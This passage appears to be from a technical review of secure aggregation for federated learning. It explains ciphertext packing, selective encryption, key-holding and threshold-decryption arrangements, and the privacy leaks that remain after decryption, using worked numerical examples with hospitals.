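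BatchCrypt, their solution, packs about 100 values into a ciphertext. It stores negative numbers in two's complement, the usual format inside computers, in which a lane of *b* bits represents −*x* as 2ᵇ − *x*. Positive and negative updates then cancel, and the decoder does not need to know how many clients contributed. Each value also has two sign bits instead of one, which agree unless the sum has grown too large. A small version with two sign bits and three value bits can represent numbers from −7 to 7:

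| Sum | In binary | What the decoder reads |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + (−6) | 00101 + 11010 = 11111 | −1 |
| 5 + 6 | 00101 + 00110 = 01011 | Too large |
| −5 + (−6) | 11011 + 11010 = 1 10101 | Too far below zero |

In the last row, a 1 carries out of the lane on the left. BatchCrypt puts padding bits between lanes to absorb such carries, but the sign bits detect only small overflows. If three clients all send 7, the sum of 21 is 10101 in binary, which decodes incorrectly as a large negative number. When clients know how many are taking part, they therefore use a coarser scale that leaves room for the largest possible sum.

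| Model | Parameters | Time per step, before and after | Reduction in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 102,000 | 212 s → 9 s | 66-fold |
| AlexNet (images) | 1.25 million | 2,726 s → 39 s | 71-fold |
| LSTM (text) | 4.02 million | 8,777 s → 95 s | 101-fold |

For AlexNet, Zhang and colleagues projected that the cloud bill for a complete training run would fall from about $83,600 to $1,200. In their summary, encrypted training was still slower than unencrypted training by a factor of 1.8 to 7.6.

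FLASHE (2021) replaces public-key encryption with random-looking masks that clients generate from a secret key they all share. With three clients and masks *F*₁ to *F*₄, client 1 adds *F*₁ − *F*₂ to its update, client 2 adds *F*₂ − *F*₃, and client 3 adds *F*₃ − *F*₄. In the sum, the masks cancel except for *F*₁ − *F*₄, which the clients can compute and subtract. Masking doesn't make the numbers longer, so they don't need packing. Jiang and colleagues reported that FLASHE added at most 6% to training time. But as in any system where all clients hold the same key, a single client could expose everyone's updates by giving the key to the server.

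### A client that overfills its lane

The four spare bits in the Paillier example are enough only if clients follow the rules. For *K* clients with *r*-bit codes and *d* spare bits, sums stay in their lanes if

*K* · (2ʳ − 1) < 2ʳ⁺ᵈ

as Meng and Lyu (2025), in *FedBit*, prove for honest clients. A Byzantine client can put a larger number in a lane without the server noticing.

Suppose ten clients share a 20-bit lane with α = 1. Nine honest clients leave the weight unchanged by each sending the code for zero, 32,768, and their sum is 294,912. The tenth sends 1,000,000, although the largest permitted code is 65,535. The total, 1,294,912, exceeds the lane's capacity of 1,048,575, so a 1 carries into the next lane and 246,336 remains. This decodes to an average change of −0.25, while an honest client could have lowered the average by at most 0.1.

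The carry does little harm, since it raises the neighbouring sum by only one step, or 0.00003, and the attacker could have put any number in that lane anyway. The bigger problem is that the client has exceeded the clipping limit undetected. A decoded sum above 655,350 would prove that someone had cheated, but 246,336 is an ordinary total. An attacker who can guess roughly what the others will send can move the average to almost any value between −1 and 1. BatchCrypt's sign bits don't prevent this, because they detect accidental overflow and an attacker can choose numbers that don't trigger them. To enforce the limit, clients would have to prove that their encrypted values are in range.

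### Packing in lattice schemes

A lattice ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers, one per coefficient, even without lanes, so using it for a single number wastes almost all of its capacity. Jiang and colleagues compared the schemes by encrypting 262,144 numbers, with and without packing, on one machine with 16 virtual processors.

| Scheme | Size, unpacked | Size, packed | Encryption, unpacked | Encryption, packed |
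|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paillier | 128 MB | 1.5 MB | 318 s | 4.0 s |
| BFV | 8,020 MB | 16 MB | 479 s | 1.7 s |
| CKKS | Out of memory | 26 MB | Out of memory | 0.3 s |
| FLASHE | 0.64 MB | Not needed | 0.2 s | Not needed |

Packed Paillier produced the smallest ciphertexts of the three public-key schemes but was the slowest. However, more recent measurements show that BFV and CKKS can use much smaller ciphertexts when they only need to support addition.

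BFV can also combine both forms of packing. Meng and Lyu divide each coefficient into lanes, as in a Paillier message. Their polynomials have 4,096 coefficients, each holding about 31 bits. Each value takes a 12-bit code plus three spare bits, so two values fit in a coefficient and 8,192 in a ciphertext. Five clients take part in each round, so a sum is at most 5 × 4,095 = 20,475, which is below the lane's limit of 32,768. The whole coefficient must also stay below its own limit after the addition, or it wraps around and corrupts both values.

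### Encrypting only part of the update

Even with packing, encryption can make the updates of large models much bigger and slower to aggregate. Jin and colleagues measured CKKS with three clients on a desktop processor. For BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, the encrypted update took up 6.8 GB, compared with 418 MB unencrypted, and aggregation took 137 seconds instead of 20. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the encrypted update took up 417 GB and aggregation took more than three and a half hours.

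FedML-HE reduces this overhead by encrypting only the parameters that would reveal the most about the training data. Before training, each client scores every parameter by how much its gradient changes when the data changes. The server averages the encrypted scores, and all clients then encrypt the same highest-scoring fraction of parameters in every round. For an image model with 86 million parameters, encrypting 10% reduced the update from 5.35 GB to 844 MB and the time from 113 to 31 seconds.

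The server can read the other 90%, so the question is how much these parameters reveal. Jin and colleagues give a theoretical answer based on differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of anything the server sees. A number ε measures the limit: the probability can change by at most a factor of e^ε, so a small ε means strong privacy. If clients add a fixed amount of random noise to every parameter and encrypt nothing, each parameter adds to ε in proportion to its sensitivity, and the total is *J*. Suppose the sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Encrypting the most sensitive share *p* leaves a fraction 1 − *p* of the parameters, whose average sensitivity is also lower by a factor of 1 − *p*. The new total is

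ε = (1 − *p*)² · *J*

This is a weak guarantee. Encrypting 10% of the parameters leaves 81% of *J*, and encrypting 30% leaves 49%. With millions of parameters, *J* is enormous unless the noise is very strong. The guarantee also holds only if the client adds noise to everything it leaves unencrypted, but noise is optional in FedML-HE. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) adds noise to all the unencrypted gradients as part of its method.

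Jin and colleagues also found that, on a small image model, encrypting the top 10% stopped one gradient inversion attack, while a random selection had to cover 42.5%. They recommend encrypting the top 30% together with the first and last layers.

Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025), including several of FedML-HE's developers, found in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* that the sensitivity score is not reliable. Against LAMP, an attack that reconstructs text, using the score to choose which parameters to encrypt failed to give adequate protection in two of three tests, even at 60% of the parameters, the most they tried. The third test needed the full 60%. Encrypting the parameters with the largest gradients worked better, needing 10% on GPT-2 and 40% on BERT. It also required no extra computation, while an approximate sensitivity score for BERT took almost an hour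 to compute. But no method was best against every attack, and the tests used only five to ten examples per data set.

Encrypting only the largest gradients can itself leak information. If each client chooses which gradients to encrypt in every round, the server can see which positions are encrypted and therefore which gradients are large. In a text model, this may reveal which words the user typed. The attack on first-layer gradients also works even if clients encrypt the bias gradient, because a weight gradient that comes from a single image still gives the server that image, except for its brightness. Encrypting the whole first layer, as Jin and colleagues advise, prevents this particular attack, but a hospital that relies on selective encryption still has to assume that nobody will find a better attack on the unencrypted gradients.

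### What encrypted averaging costs now

The toolkits that institutions use rely on different encryption schemes. FATE used Paillier with a 2,048-bit key by default when Zhang and colleagues tested it. NVIDIA FLARE and IBM's federated learning library both use Microsoft SEAL, a lattice encryption library. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, FLARE ran out of memory with BERT on a 32 GB machine. FLARE could also encrypt a random part of the model, but the effect on privacy was unclear.

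*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* provides the most detailed recent measurements of lattice schemes. It compares two designs for 32 clients and 16.4 million model parameters. In the first, each client encrypts with its own key. In the second, clients encrypt with a joint public key, and each holds a share of the secret key for threshold decryption. All programs ran on a single thread of an Intel Xeon Gold 6342 server processor. The sizes in the table follow from the encryption parameters.

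| Design | Encryption | Addition | Decryption | Total | Encrypted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFV, own keys | 2.6 s | 1.4 s | 2.1 s | 6.1 s | 86 MB |
| CKKS, own keys | 2.5 s | 1.4 s | 2.3 s | 6.4 s | 86 MB |
| BFV, joint key | 6.5 s | 2.4 s | 28.8 s | 37.7 s | 492 MB |
| CKKS, joint key | 12.6 s | 3.1 s | 37.3 s | 53.0 s | 492 MB |

An unencrypted update with 32-bit numbers would be 66 MB, so the design with separate keys adds only about 30%. It sends one polynomial per ciphertext instead of two and uses a much smaller modulus. The joint-key design needs a large modulus mainly to fit smudging noise, which is extra randomness added at decryption to hide information about the secret key.

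On a slow connection, the difference in size matters more than the difference in computing time. The slowest link Jiang and colleagues measured between data centres carried 40 megabits per second. At that speed, 86 MB takes 17 seconds to upload and 492 MB takes 98 seconds.

How much encryption slows training also depends on how much work clients do between uploads. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) found that CKKS added less than 3.4% to computing time per round, and that encryption took about seven times as long as decryption. But in the larger experiments by Meng and Lyu, encryption on an ordinary processor took up about half of each round. Federated averaging has clients take many local steps between uploads, so it reduces encryption's share of computing time as well as the amount of communication.

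Recent figures for Paillier are less informative. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) estimates that 2,048-bit Paillier is about 34 times slower than a masking method with 1,000 clients, but extrapolates this from a test with ten. The running time also grows with each separately encrypted parameter, which packing would largely avoid.

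### What faster hardware changes

Meng and Lyu moved encryption and decryption to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured for a particular task. On the CIFAR-10 image data set, encryption time fell from about 11 seconds to 0.42 seconds, and the time for a whole round fell from 21.3 seconds to 9.3. The paper identifies the model as ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters, but the reported traffic of 357 MB per client and round would fit a model with about 11 million. The 26-fold gain in encryption speed over their own software is a better measure of the chip's contribution than their reported speed-up of more than a thousandfold over BatchCrypt, which compares different schemes on different machines. The chip does not make the ciphertexts smaller, so Meng and Lyu use packing for that.

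Another approach moves work from the client to the server. The client encrypts its update with a conventional cipher, which is fast and barely increases its size, and the server converts the result into a BFV ciphertext without decrypting it. *Federated Learning* (2025) tested this with a cipher called PASTA. The client's encryption time fell from 3.18 to 0.33 seconds and total traffic halved, but the server took 1,451 seconds to convert one client's update of only 8,000 parameters. This makes little sense for hospitals, which have good connections and would spend more time waiting for the server than they saved on encryption.

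In *FPGA Acceleration of Homomorphic Encryption Assisted Federated Learning*, Aboelenien, Alsharkawy and colleagues (2026) built a circuit for adding Paillier ciphertexts. With three clients, it took 1.476 milliseconds per parameter, 123 times as long as averaging unencrypted numbers on an ordinary processor. At that rate, aggregating a million-parameter model would take about 25 minutes per round. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues added updates from ten clients in about 0.004 milliseconds per parameter, using packed Paillier ciphertexts and no special hardware.

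## Who holds the decryption key

The key that decrypts the encrypted total can usually decrypt each client's update too, so the server must not have it. Designers have given the key to the clients, to an outside authority, or to several parties who can use it only together. This choice determines whose collusion would expose an update and whether a round can finish when a client drops out.

### One key for all clients

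In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017), Phong, Aono and colleagues have all clients share one key pair. The clients generate it together and keep the secret key from the server. The server stores the model's weights in encrypted form and adds each encrypted gradient as it arrives. Clients download the encrypted weights, decrypt them and continue training, so only they see the model unencrypted. BatchCrypt works similarly, but one client generates the keys and passes them to the others.

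Dropouts cause little trouble here, because the server can add whatever arrives and any client can decrypt the result. But as with FLASHE, one client working with the server is enough to expose every client's updates. Private connections to the server only stop clients from intercepting each other's ciphertexts. If fifty hospitals share a key, an attacker who controls the server has to break into only one of them to decrypt all their updates, including those from earlier rounds if the server kept them.

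Researchers disagree about whether a common key is acceptable. Mansouri and colleagues conclude that schemes with one, including those of Phong and colleagues and BatchCrypt, should not count as secure. In *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa call a single key the simplest and most efficient choice where private connections exist and nobody colludes, and they point out that hospitals know each other and can sign agreements before training. Such agreements may well keep honest hospitals from colluding, but they don't protect against a stolen key.

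*Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) reduces the risk a little. Each client adds an extra layer of protection to its message so that other clients cannot read it if they intercept it. The design still assumes that no client colludes with the server.

### An outside key authority

The decryption key can instead belong to an authority that has no data. The authority generates the key pair and publishes the public key. The server adds the encrypted updates and sends the encrypted total to the authority, which decrypts it and returns the result. Clients who collude with the server don't have the decryption key, so they can only subtract their own updates from the total. Decryption still works if clients drop out, since it does not involve them. But if the server and the authority collude, they can decrypt every client's update.

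The server can hide the total from the authority. Suppose the three hospitals' total is 20. The server can add a random number, say 700, to the encrypted total before sending it. The authority decrypts the result and gets 720, from which it learns nothing about the total, and the server subtracts 700 from the answer. The random number also makes it harder for the authority to notice when a malicious server sends one client's update instead of the total. Some robust aggregation rules use the same two parties to compare encrypted values.

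Functional encryption gives the authority more control. As Mansouri and colleagues describe it, the authority keeps a master key and issues the server a key that decrypts only one weighted sum of the updates. For three hospitals, the server would request a key for the weights (1, 1, 1). If hospital C drops out, the server requests one for (1, 1, 0) instead. The authority has to be online in every round and must refuse to issue a key for (1, 0, 0), which would reveal hospital A's update. It must never issue keys for both (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) in the same round, because the difference between the two results is C's update.

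### Keys that open only the sum

Shi, Chan and colleagues (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation of Time-Series Data*, found a way for the server to have a key that is useless for individual updates. A trusted dealer gives a secret number to each client and another to the server, chosen so that all of them add up to zero. After that, the dealer can leave. In each round, everyone computes a number *v* from the round's label with a hash function, which makes *v* unpredictable. Client *i*, with key *s*ᵢ, encrypts *x*ᵢ as

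*c*ᵢ = *g*^*x*ᵢ · *v*^*s*ᵢ

The server multiplies all the ciphertexts, then multiplies the result by *v* raised to its own key. The powers of *v* cancel, leaving *g* raised to the sum. The server then finds the sum by search, as in exponential ElGamal.

In an example modulo 23, *g* = 2 and *v* = 3. Two clients have the keys 4 and 5, and the server has 2. The keys add up to 11, which counts as zero in the exponent of 3 because 3¹¹ is 1 modulo 23. The first client encrypts 2 as 2² · 3⁴, which is 2 modulo 23, and the second encrypts 3 as 2³ · 3⁵, which is 12. The server computes 2 · 12 · 3² = 216, which is 9 modulo 23. Since 2⁵ is also 9 modulo 23, the sum is 5.

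If the server leaves out a ciphertext, the powers of *v* do not cancel and the server learns nothing. The same keys work in every round because *v* changes each time. But a client must encrypt only once per round, because using the same *v* twice is as unsafe as reusing a Paillier mask.

The drawback is that no one can read the total if even one client is missing. *Privacy-Preserving Stream Aggregation with Fault Tolerance* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2011) addresses this by having clients encrypt separately for nested groups, such as groups of two, four and eight. When a client fails, the server adds up the sums of the largest groups with no missing member. The server therefore sees the sums of small groups, which is one reason clients add random noise to their values. The dealer is also a risk because it knows every key at the start. According to Mansouri and colleagues, later schemes work without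 a dealer.

### Aggregator obliviousness

Shi and colleagues also introduced aggregator obliviousness, which means that the server and any clients colluding with it learn only the sum of the other clients' inputs. They define it through a guessing game, like the one for semantic security. The attacker may request encryptions of values it chooses, and may take over the server and any of the clients, which gives it their keys. It then picks some clients it has not taken over, proposes two sets of values for them, receives encryptions of one set, and has to guess which set was encrypted. A scheme is aggregator oblivious if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than chance.

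If the attacker has the server's key and has picked all the remaining clients, both sets of values in the game must have the same sum, since otherwise the total would reveal which set was used. Suppose the server colludes with hospital C. The attacker might propose that A and B send either 20 and −30 or −15 and 5. Both pairs add up to −10, and the attacker must not be able to tell which pair they sent.

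An attacker without the server's key may propose sets of inputs with different sums, and must still be unable to tell which set was encrypted. Clients who collude only with each other must therefore not learn even the total. A scheme in which all clients share one decryption key fails this test, because an attacker who takes over one client can decrypt everything.

### Should the server see the total?

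Keeping the total from clients, as the definition requires, suits the applications Shi and colleagues had in mind, such as smart electricity meters, where the grid operator needs the total and the meters get nothing back. In federated learning, however, the clients need the total to continue training. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues point out that under a widely used definition of federated learning, the server only has to coordinate the work, so it does not need to see the total. They propose a definition in which the clients always receive the total and the server receives it only when necessary, for instance at the end of training.

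Hiding the total from the server can help protect the training data, because the total still reveals something about that data and the server would otherwise see one in every round. In some lattice schemes, decrypted results can also leak information about the secret key. But a server that cannot read the total cannot test the model or notice that training has gone wrong. If the hospitals' total were 520 instead of 20, one of them would have to report the problem. Hiding the total also achieves little if a client passes the model on.

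When ten hospitals rent a server from a cloud company, it seems sensible to hide the model from the company, which has no need for it. But a company that trains a keyboard app on its customers' phones wants the model for itself.

### A key in several pieces

In threshold decryption, several parties each hold a share of the secret key, and a set number of them must take part to decrypt. Multiparty lattice schemes let the clients create these shares without anyone ever knowing the whole key.

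The clients first agree on a random polynomial *p*₁. Client *i* picks a secret key *s*ᵢ and a small error *e*ᵢ, and publishes −*s*ᵢ · *p*₁ + *e*ᵢ. The sum of these published values is *p*₀, and the pair (*p*₀, *p*₁) is an ordinary public key whose secret key *s* is the sum of all the *s*ᵢ.

In each round, the clients encrypt with this joint key as in BFV or CKKS, and the server adds their ciphertexts to get a pair (*c*₀, *c*₁). Decryption requires computing *c*₀ + *s* · *c*₁. Each client computes *s*ᵢ · *c*₁, adds smudging noise and sends the result as its decryption share. The shares add up to *s* · *c*₁ plus noise, and adding *c*₀ leaves the scaled total with a small error. Without the smudging noise, anyone who knew *c*₁ could work out a client's key from its share.

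The table shows these steps for three hospitals, using single numbers instead of polynomials. The arithmetic is modulo 1000, the scale factor is 50, and *p*₁ is 321.

| Hospital | Secret key | Published value | Message | Ciphertext | Decryption share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 359 | 4 | (635, 642) | 291 |
| B | 1 | 678 | 9 | (731, 680) | 640 |
| C | 1 | 680 | 2 | (817, 322) | 646 |
| Sum, modulo 1000 | 4 | 717 | 15 | (183, 644) | 577 |

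Adding 183 and 577 gives 760. Dividing by 50 gives 15.2, which rounds to 15.

Whoever collects the decryption shares learns the total. The clients can send them to the server or exchange them only among themselves. Even if the server colludes with A and B, they still lack C's part of the key, so the scheme is secure against the server and all but one of the clients.

If a client drops out before encrypting, the remaining ciphertexts still add up correctly. But every client has to help decrypt, including those that sent no update. Without C's share, the calculation gives 114 instead of 760, and 114 decodes to a meaningless 2.

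*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) replaced a single decrypter with joint decryption in a survival analysis of lymphoma patients at three sites. The sites built the joint key in a chain, each adding its contribution to what the previous site had sent. Every coefficient of the model matched the unencrypted calculation to within two trillionths, so joint decryption lost almost no accuracy in this analysis.

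Servers can hold the key shares instead of clients. *PoCoFL* (2026) splits an ElGamal key among three servers, all of which must help to decrypt. Clients can then drop out freely, and updates stay private unless all three servers collude. In the prototype, however, a trusted dealer generates the key, so the dealer could decrypt every update.

### Decrypting when some clients are missing

*Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Hosseini, Chen and Khisti, 2025) changes the setup so that any *t* of the *K* clients can decrypt together. It uses Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a secret in a random polynomial. With *t* = 2, the polynomial is a straight line and the secret is its height at zero. Finding that height takes two points on the line, because a single point is consistent with every possible value of the secret.

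Each hospital draws a line through its own secret key and sends every hospital one point on it.

| Line | Height at 1, for A | Height at 2, for B | Height at 3, for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's: 2 + 5*x* | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| B's: 1 + 3*x* | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| C's: 1 + 2*x* | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Sum: 4 + 10*x* | 14 | 24 | 34 |

Each hospital adds up the heights it receives, so A ends up with 14, B with 24 and C with 34. These points lie on a line through the joint secret key, 4, which nobody knows. A and B could recover it as 2 × 14 − 24 = 4. (The real scheme uses random numbers modulo a large prime.)

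To decrypt without carrying out that calculation on the key itself, each hospital multiplies its point by its coefficient and by *c*₁, then adds smudging noise before sending the result. In the earlier example, *c*₁ was 644, so A computes 2 × 14 × 644, which is 32 modulo 1000, and B computes −24 × 644, which is 544. Without the noise, these sum to 576, the same as 4 × 644 modulo 1000. Adding 183 gives 759, which decodes to 15. This total includes C's update even though C was offline for the decryption.

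Tolerating dropouts makes collusion easier. Any *t* clients can reconstruct the key and, with the server's help, read every update from every round. Hosseini and colleagues prove security against *t* − 1 colluding clients, or against the server colluding with *t* − 2 clients. In one experiment with 128 clients, they set *t* to 96, so 32 clients could drop out, and the server could collude with up to 94 clients without learning an individual update.

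A client that joins late can encrypt immediately but has no share of the key. In Hosseini and colleagues' scheme, *t* existing clients give it one. For a fourth hospital, D, the share is the height at 4, which is 44. This equals −2 × 14 + 3 × 24, so A sends −28, B sends 72, and D adds them. As they describe this step, D can also recover the whole secret key. It knows the factors −2 and 3, so it can divide by them to get A's and B's shares, 14 and 24, and compute the key from those. A and B could prevent this by first adding random numbers that cancel in the sum.

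The time per round grew in proportion to the number of clients, and the one-off setup time grew with the square of that number. With eight clients and a model of 600,000 parameters, one training step took 12.3 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds unencrypted. Compressing the gradients tenfold before encryption cut the encrypted step to 4.4 seconds and lowered accuracy only from 95.4% to 95.2%. These times are probably too optimistic, because the 60-bit modulus used in the experiments is too small for the amount of smudging noise that researchers now recommend.

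*An Ultra-Robust Privacy Preserving Scheme for Federated Learning using Distributed Homomorphic Encryption* (Mastour, Sliman and colleagues, 2026) also combines distributed encryption with secret sharing, and came within 1% of FedAvg's accuracy on two small image data sets. But letting a different group decrypt each time may create a new weakness. *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (2026) reports that an attacker can break some threshold schemes by combining decryption shares from different groups, which cancels the smudging noise and reveals shares of the key. MOSAIC-FL therefore generates new keys in every round. The scheme of Hosseini and colleagues changes the group but keeps the key, so it is worth checking whether the attack applies before using it.

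### A separate key for each client

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues dropped the joint public key. Each client *i* picks a secret key *s*ᵢ, and the clients together generate random polynomials *r*ᵢ, one for each client, that add up to zero. In each round, all clients use the same fresh random polynomial *a*, which they can derive from a shared seed. Client *i* encrypts its message *m*ᵢ as

*b*ᵢ = Δ*m*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ − *a* · (*s*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ)

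where Δ is the scale factor and *e*ᵢ a small error. The server adds the ciphertexts, and the *r*ᵢ cancel. To decrypt, each client provides

*h*ᵢ = *a* · *s*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ + a fresh small error

Adding all the *h*ᵢ removes both the keys and the original errors, leaving the scaled total and the fresh errors. The original errors can be removed because each client chose its own *e*ᵢ and can subtract it. With a joint public key, part of the noise comes from errors in the key that no client knows in full, so the clients have to mask it with much larger smudging noise.

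In the toy version, with *a* = 321, the three hospitals send these numbers:

| Hospital | Message | *s*ᵢ | *r*ᵢ | Ciphertext *b*ᵢ | Decryption share *h*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 300 | 654 | 248 |
| B | 9 | 12 | 450 | 146 | 853 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 250 | 247 | 604 |
| Sum, modulo 1000 | 15 | 24 | 0 | 47 | 705 |

The total is 47 + 705 = 752, which decodes to 15. The *r*ᵢ protect individual updates. If the server adds A's two numbers, it gets 902, which decodes to 18 and reveals nothing about A's update. Without *r*ᵢ, the sum would be 202, which decodes to A's update, 4.

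The clients can send their decryption shares either to the server or to one client that computes the total for the others. In the second case, the server never sees the total. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues prove that the protocol is private against a semi-honest server that colludes with all but one of the clients. The proof requires a new *a* for every ciphertext, because reusing one would again reveal how much an update had changed.

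Dropouts are the main drawback. If C drops out after setup, the remaining *r*ᵢ no longer add up to zero, so the round fails and the clients have to repeat the setup without C. Setup took each client about 14 milliseconds with 32 clients and less than a second with 512, so they could repeat it in every round.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient and Multi-Private Key Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning*, also let clients choose their own keys, but only the server can decrypt the total, with help from the online clients. They say the scheme tolerates all but two of the clients colluding with the server or dropping out. As they describe the scheme, however, the server can read every update without anyone's help. The encryption resembles Paillier's but uses a public prime *p* in place of *n*, so Paillier's secret λ is replaced by *p* − 1, which anyone can compute and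 use to remove the masks.

### Masks instead of a key

Secure aggregation can also work without a decryption key. In the masking method, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have weighted updates of 20, −30 and 30, and work modulo 1000. A and B agree on 410, A and C on 150, and B and C on 275.

- A sends 20 + 410 + 150 = 580.
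- B sends −30 − 410 + 275 = −165, which is 835 modulo 1000.
- C sends 30 − 150 − 275 = −395, which is 605.

The server adds these to get 2,020, which is 20 modulo 1,000. It always learns the total, because nothing remains to decrypt. If it colludes with C, it knows C's masks but not the mask of 410 that A and B share, so it learns only the sum of A's and B's updates.

If C drops out after the others have sent their numbers, the server is left with 415. The true sum of A and B is −10, and the other 425 comes from the masks they share with C. A team at Google led by Bonawitz solved this in 2017 by having each client secret-share the seeds of its masks. If enough clients remain, they can together reconstruct C's masks, and the server subtracts them.

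That creates a new problem if C was only slow. The server now knows C's masks, so when C's masked update, 605, arrives, the server can add 150 and 275 to get 1,030 and read C's update, 30. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own and secret-shares that too. The other clients reveal a client's pairwise masks if it dropped out or its second mask if it stayed, but never both.

Like FLASHE, this method is fast and does not enlarge the updates. But clients need new masks in every round, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. Later versions have each client share masks with only some of the others. In tests by Hosseini and colleagues, the Google scheme was faster than threshold encryption for small groups but fell far behind as the number of clients approached 200. Mansouri and colleagues counted 37 cryptographic designs for federated learning, 20 of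 them built on it. They attributed the limited use of additively homomorphic encryption mainly to its trouble with dropouts.

Masking has a further disadvantage for robust aggregation, because a single masked update looks random until the server adds all the others, and there is no key holder who could help the server examine it.

The table compares the arrangements when all parties are semi-honest. None of them can protect the only honest client from colluders who learn the total.

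| Arrangement | Who learns the total | Collusion it survives | If a client drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clients share a key | Clients | Clients with each other, if connections are private; not the server with even one client | The round continues |
| One outside authority has the key | Authority, or only the server if it disguises the total | Server with any clients, but not with the authority | The round continues |
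| A dealer issues keys that cancel | Server | Server with any clients, but not with the dealer | The round fails, unless clients also encrypt for smaller groups |
| Three outside servers hold shares | Whoever collects the decryption shares | Any two of the three, with any clients | The round continues |
| All clients hold shares of a joint key | Clients, and the server if they choose | Server with all but one client | Decryption fails |
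| Any *t* of *K* clients can decrypt | Server | Server with *t* − 2 clients | The round continues if *t* clients remain |
| Each client has its own key | Clients, and the server if they choose | Server with all but one client | Clients repeat the setup |
| Pairs of clients share masks | Server | Server with all but one client; fewer if clients secret-share their masks | The round fails, unless enough others can rebuild the masks |

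## What decryption can still reveal

Semantic security does not prevent leaks through decryption. In each round, whoever holds the key decrypts a total that depends on every client's data. A malicious server may also get the key holder to decrypt a single update instead of the total. In lattice schemes, decrypted results can reveal the secret key.

### Subtracting one total from another

A server that colludes with all clients but one can subtract their updates from the decrypted sum to get the remaining client's update, so security claims exclude this case. For example, *Privacy-preserving Federated Learning based on Multi-key Homomorphic Encryption* (2021) claims protection for *N* devices only if fewer than *N* − 1 of them collude with the server.

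A server can sometimes recover one client's update without accomplices by comparing two totals. Suppose hospitals A, B and C send 20, −30 and 30, which add up to 20. C misses the next round, A and B send the same values again, and the total is −10. The difference between the totals, 30, is C's update.

For this to work, the server must see both totals and know who took part, and A and B must send nearly the same updates in both rounds. In ordinary training they don't, because the model has changed and clients draw new random batches. If A sends 18 and B sends −27 in the second round, the total is −9 and the server gets 29 instead of 30. This error is small, but with 100 clients the server's estimate would include the changes in 99 other updates. If those changes are independent and similar in size, the error grows with the square root of their number. A malicious server can avoid this error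 by sending out the same model twice, at least when clients compute their gradients on all their data. It can also get an exact difference by asking the key holder to decrypt two overlapping sums of the same ciphertexts.

Even if the key holder refuses to decrypt small groups, the server can still work out a single hospital's value by combining totals. Suppose it obtains only totals of two hospitals each: −10 for A and B, 50 for A and C, and 0 for B and C. These add up to 40, which counts every hospital twice, so all three together sent 20. Subtracting the −10 for A and B gives C's 30 again. It is safer for the key holder to decrypt only one total from each set of ciphertexts.

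A malicious server can also create fake clients. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) describes a server that surrounds a real client with fake ones whose updates it knows. Public-key cryptography ensures that only the owner of a key can read a message, but not that the owner is a genuine client. Ten hospitals can check the list of participants by calling each other, but a mobile device has to rely on the server for that information.

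Even in a total from a thousand genuine clients, some entries may come from only one. In a text model, for example, only clients who typed a rare word send a non-zero gradient for it. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) considers a malicious server that alters the model to produce more of these isolated entries. Its defence reveals an entry of the total only if enough clients contributed to it. But the defence also shows the server and the decrypting parties which entries each client filled, which may reveal which words the client typed.

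### Adding noise to the total

Encryption controls who sees the total, and differential privacy limits what they can learn from it about any one person. This limit holds even if an attacker knows everyone else's data and subtracts their contributions from the total. Each total that clients release adds to the privacy loss ε, so they have to choose the noise for all of training rather than for one round.

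The amount of noise depends on what the clients want to hide. Suppose the three hospitals train in single steps and limit each scan's contribution to one weight to 0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 2, four times that limit, turns the total of 20 into about 18 or 22, so the weight changes by 0.018 or 0.022 instead of 0.020. Hiding a whole hospital, whose contribution may reach 60, requires a standard deviation of 240 at the same ratio, which is twelve times the total. Small groups of hospitals may therefore be able to protect individual patients, but not the hospitals themselves. Real models need relatively more noise than this example, because the limit applies to a scan's combined contribution to all the weights.

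Who adds the noise also matters. If the server adds it after decryption, the server has already seen the exact total. If each client adds enough to protect its own update, the total has more noise than it needs. With encryption, each client can instead add a small share of the noise before encrypting, so that only the total has the full amount. For example, if there are 100 clients and the noise in the total should have a standard deviation of 10, each client adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, because √100 × 1 = 10. Without encryption, each client would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 100.

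Colluding clients know their own noise and can subtract it. If 75 of the 100 collude, the remaining noise is √25 × 1 = 5, half the target. To reach the target with only 25 honest participants, each client must add noise of 2, which raises the noise in the full total to 20. Dropouts weaken the protection in the same way.

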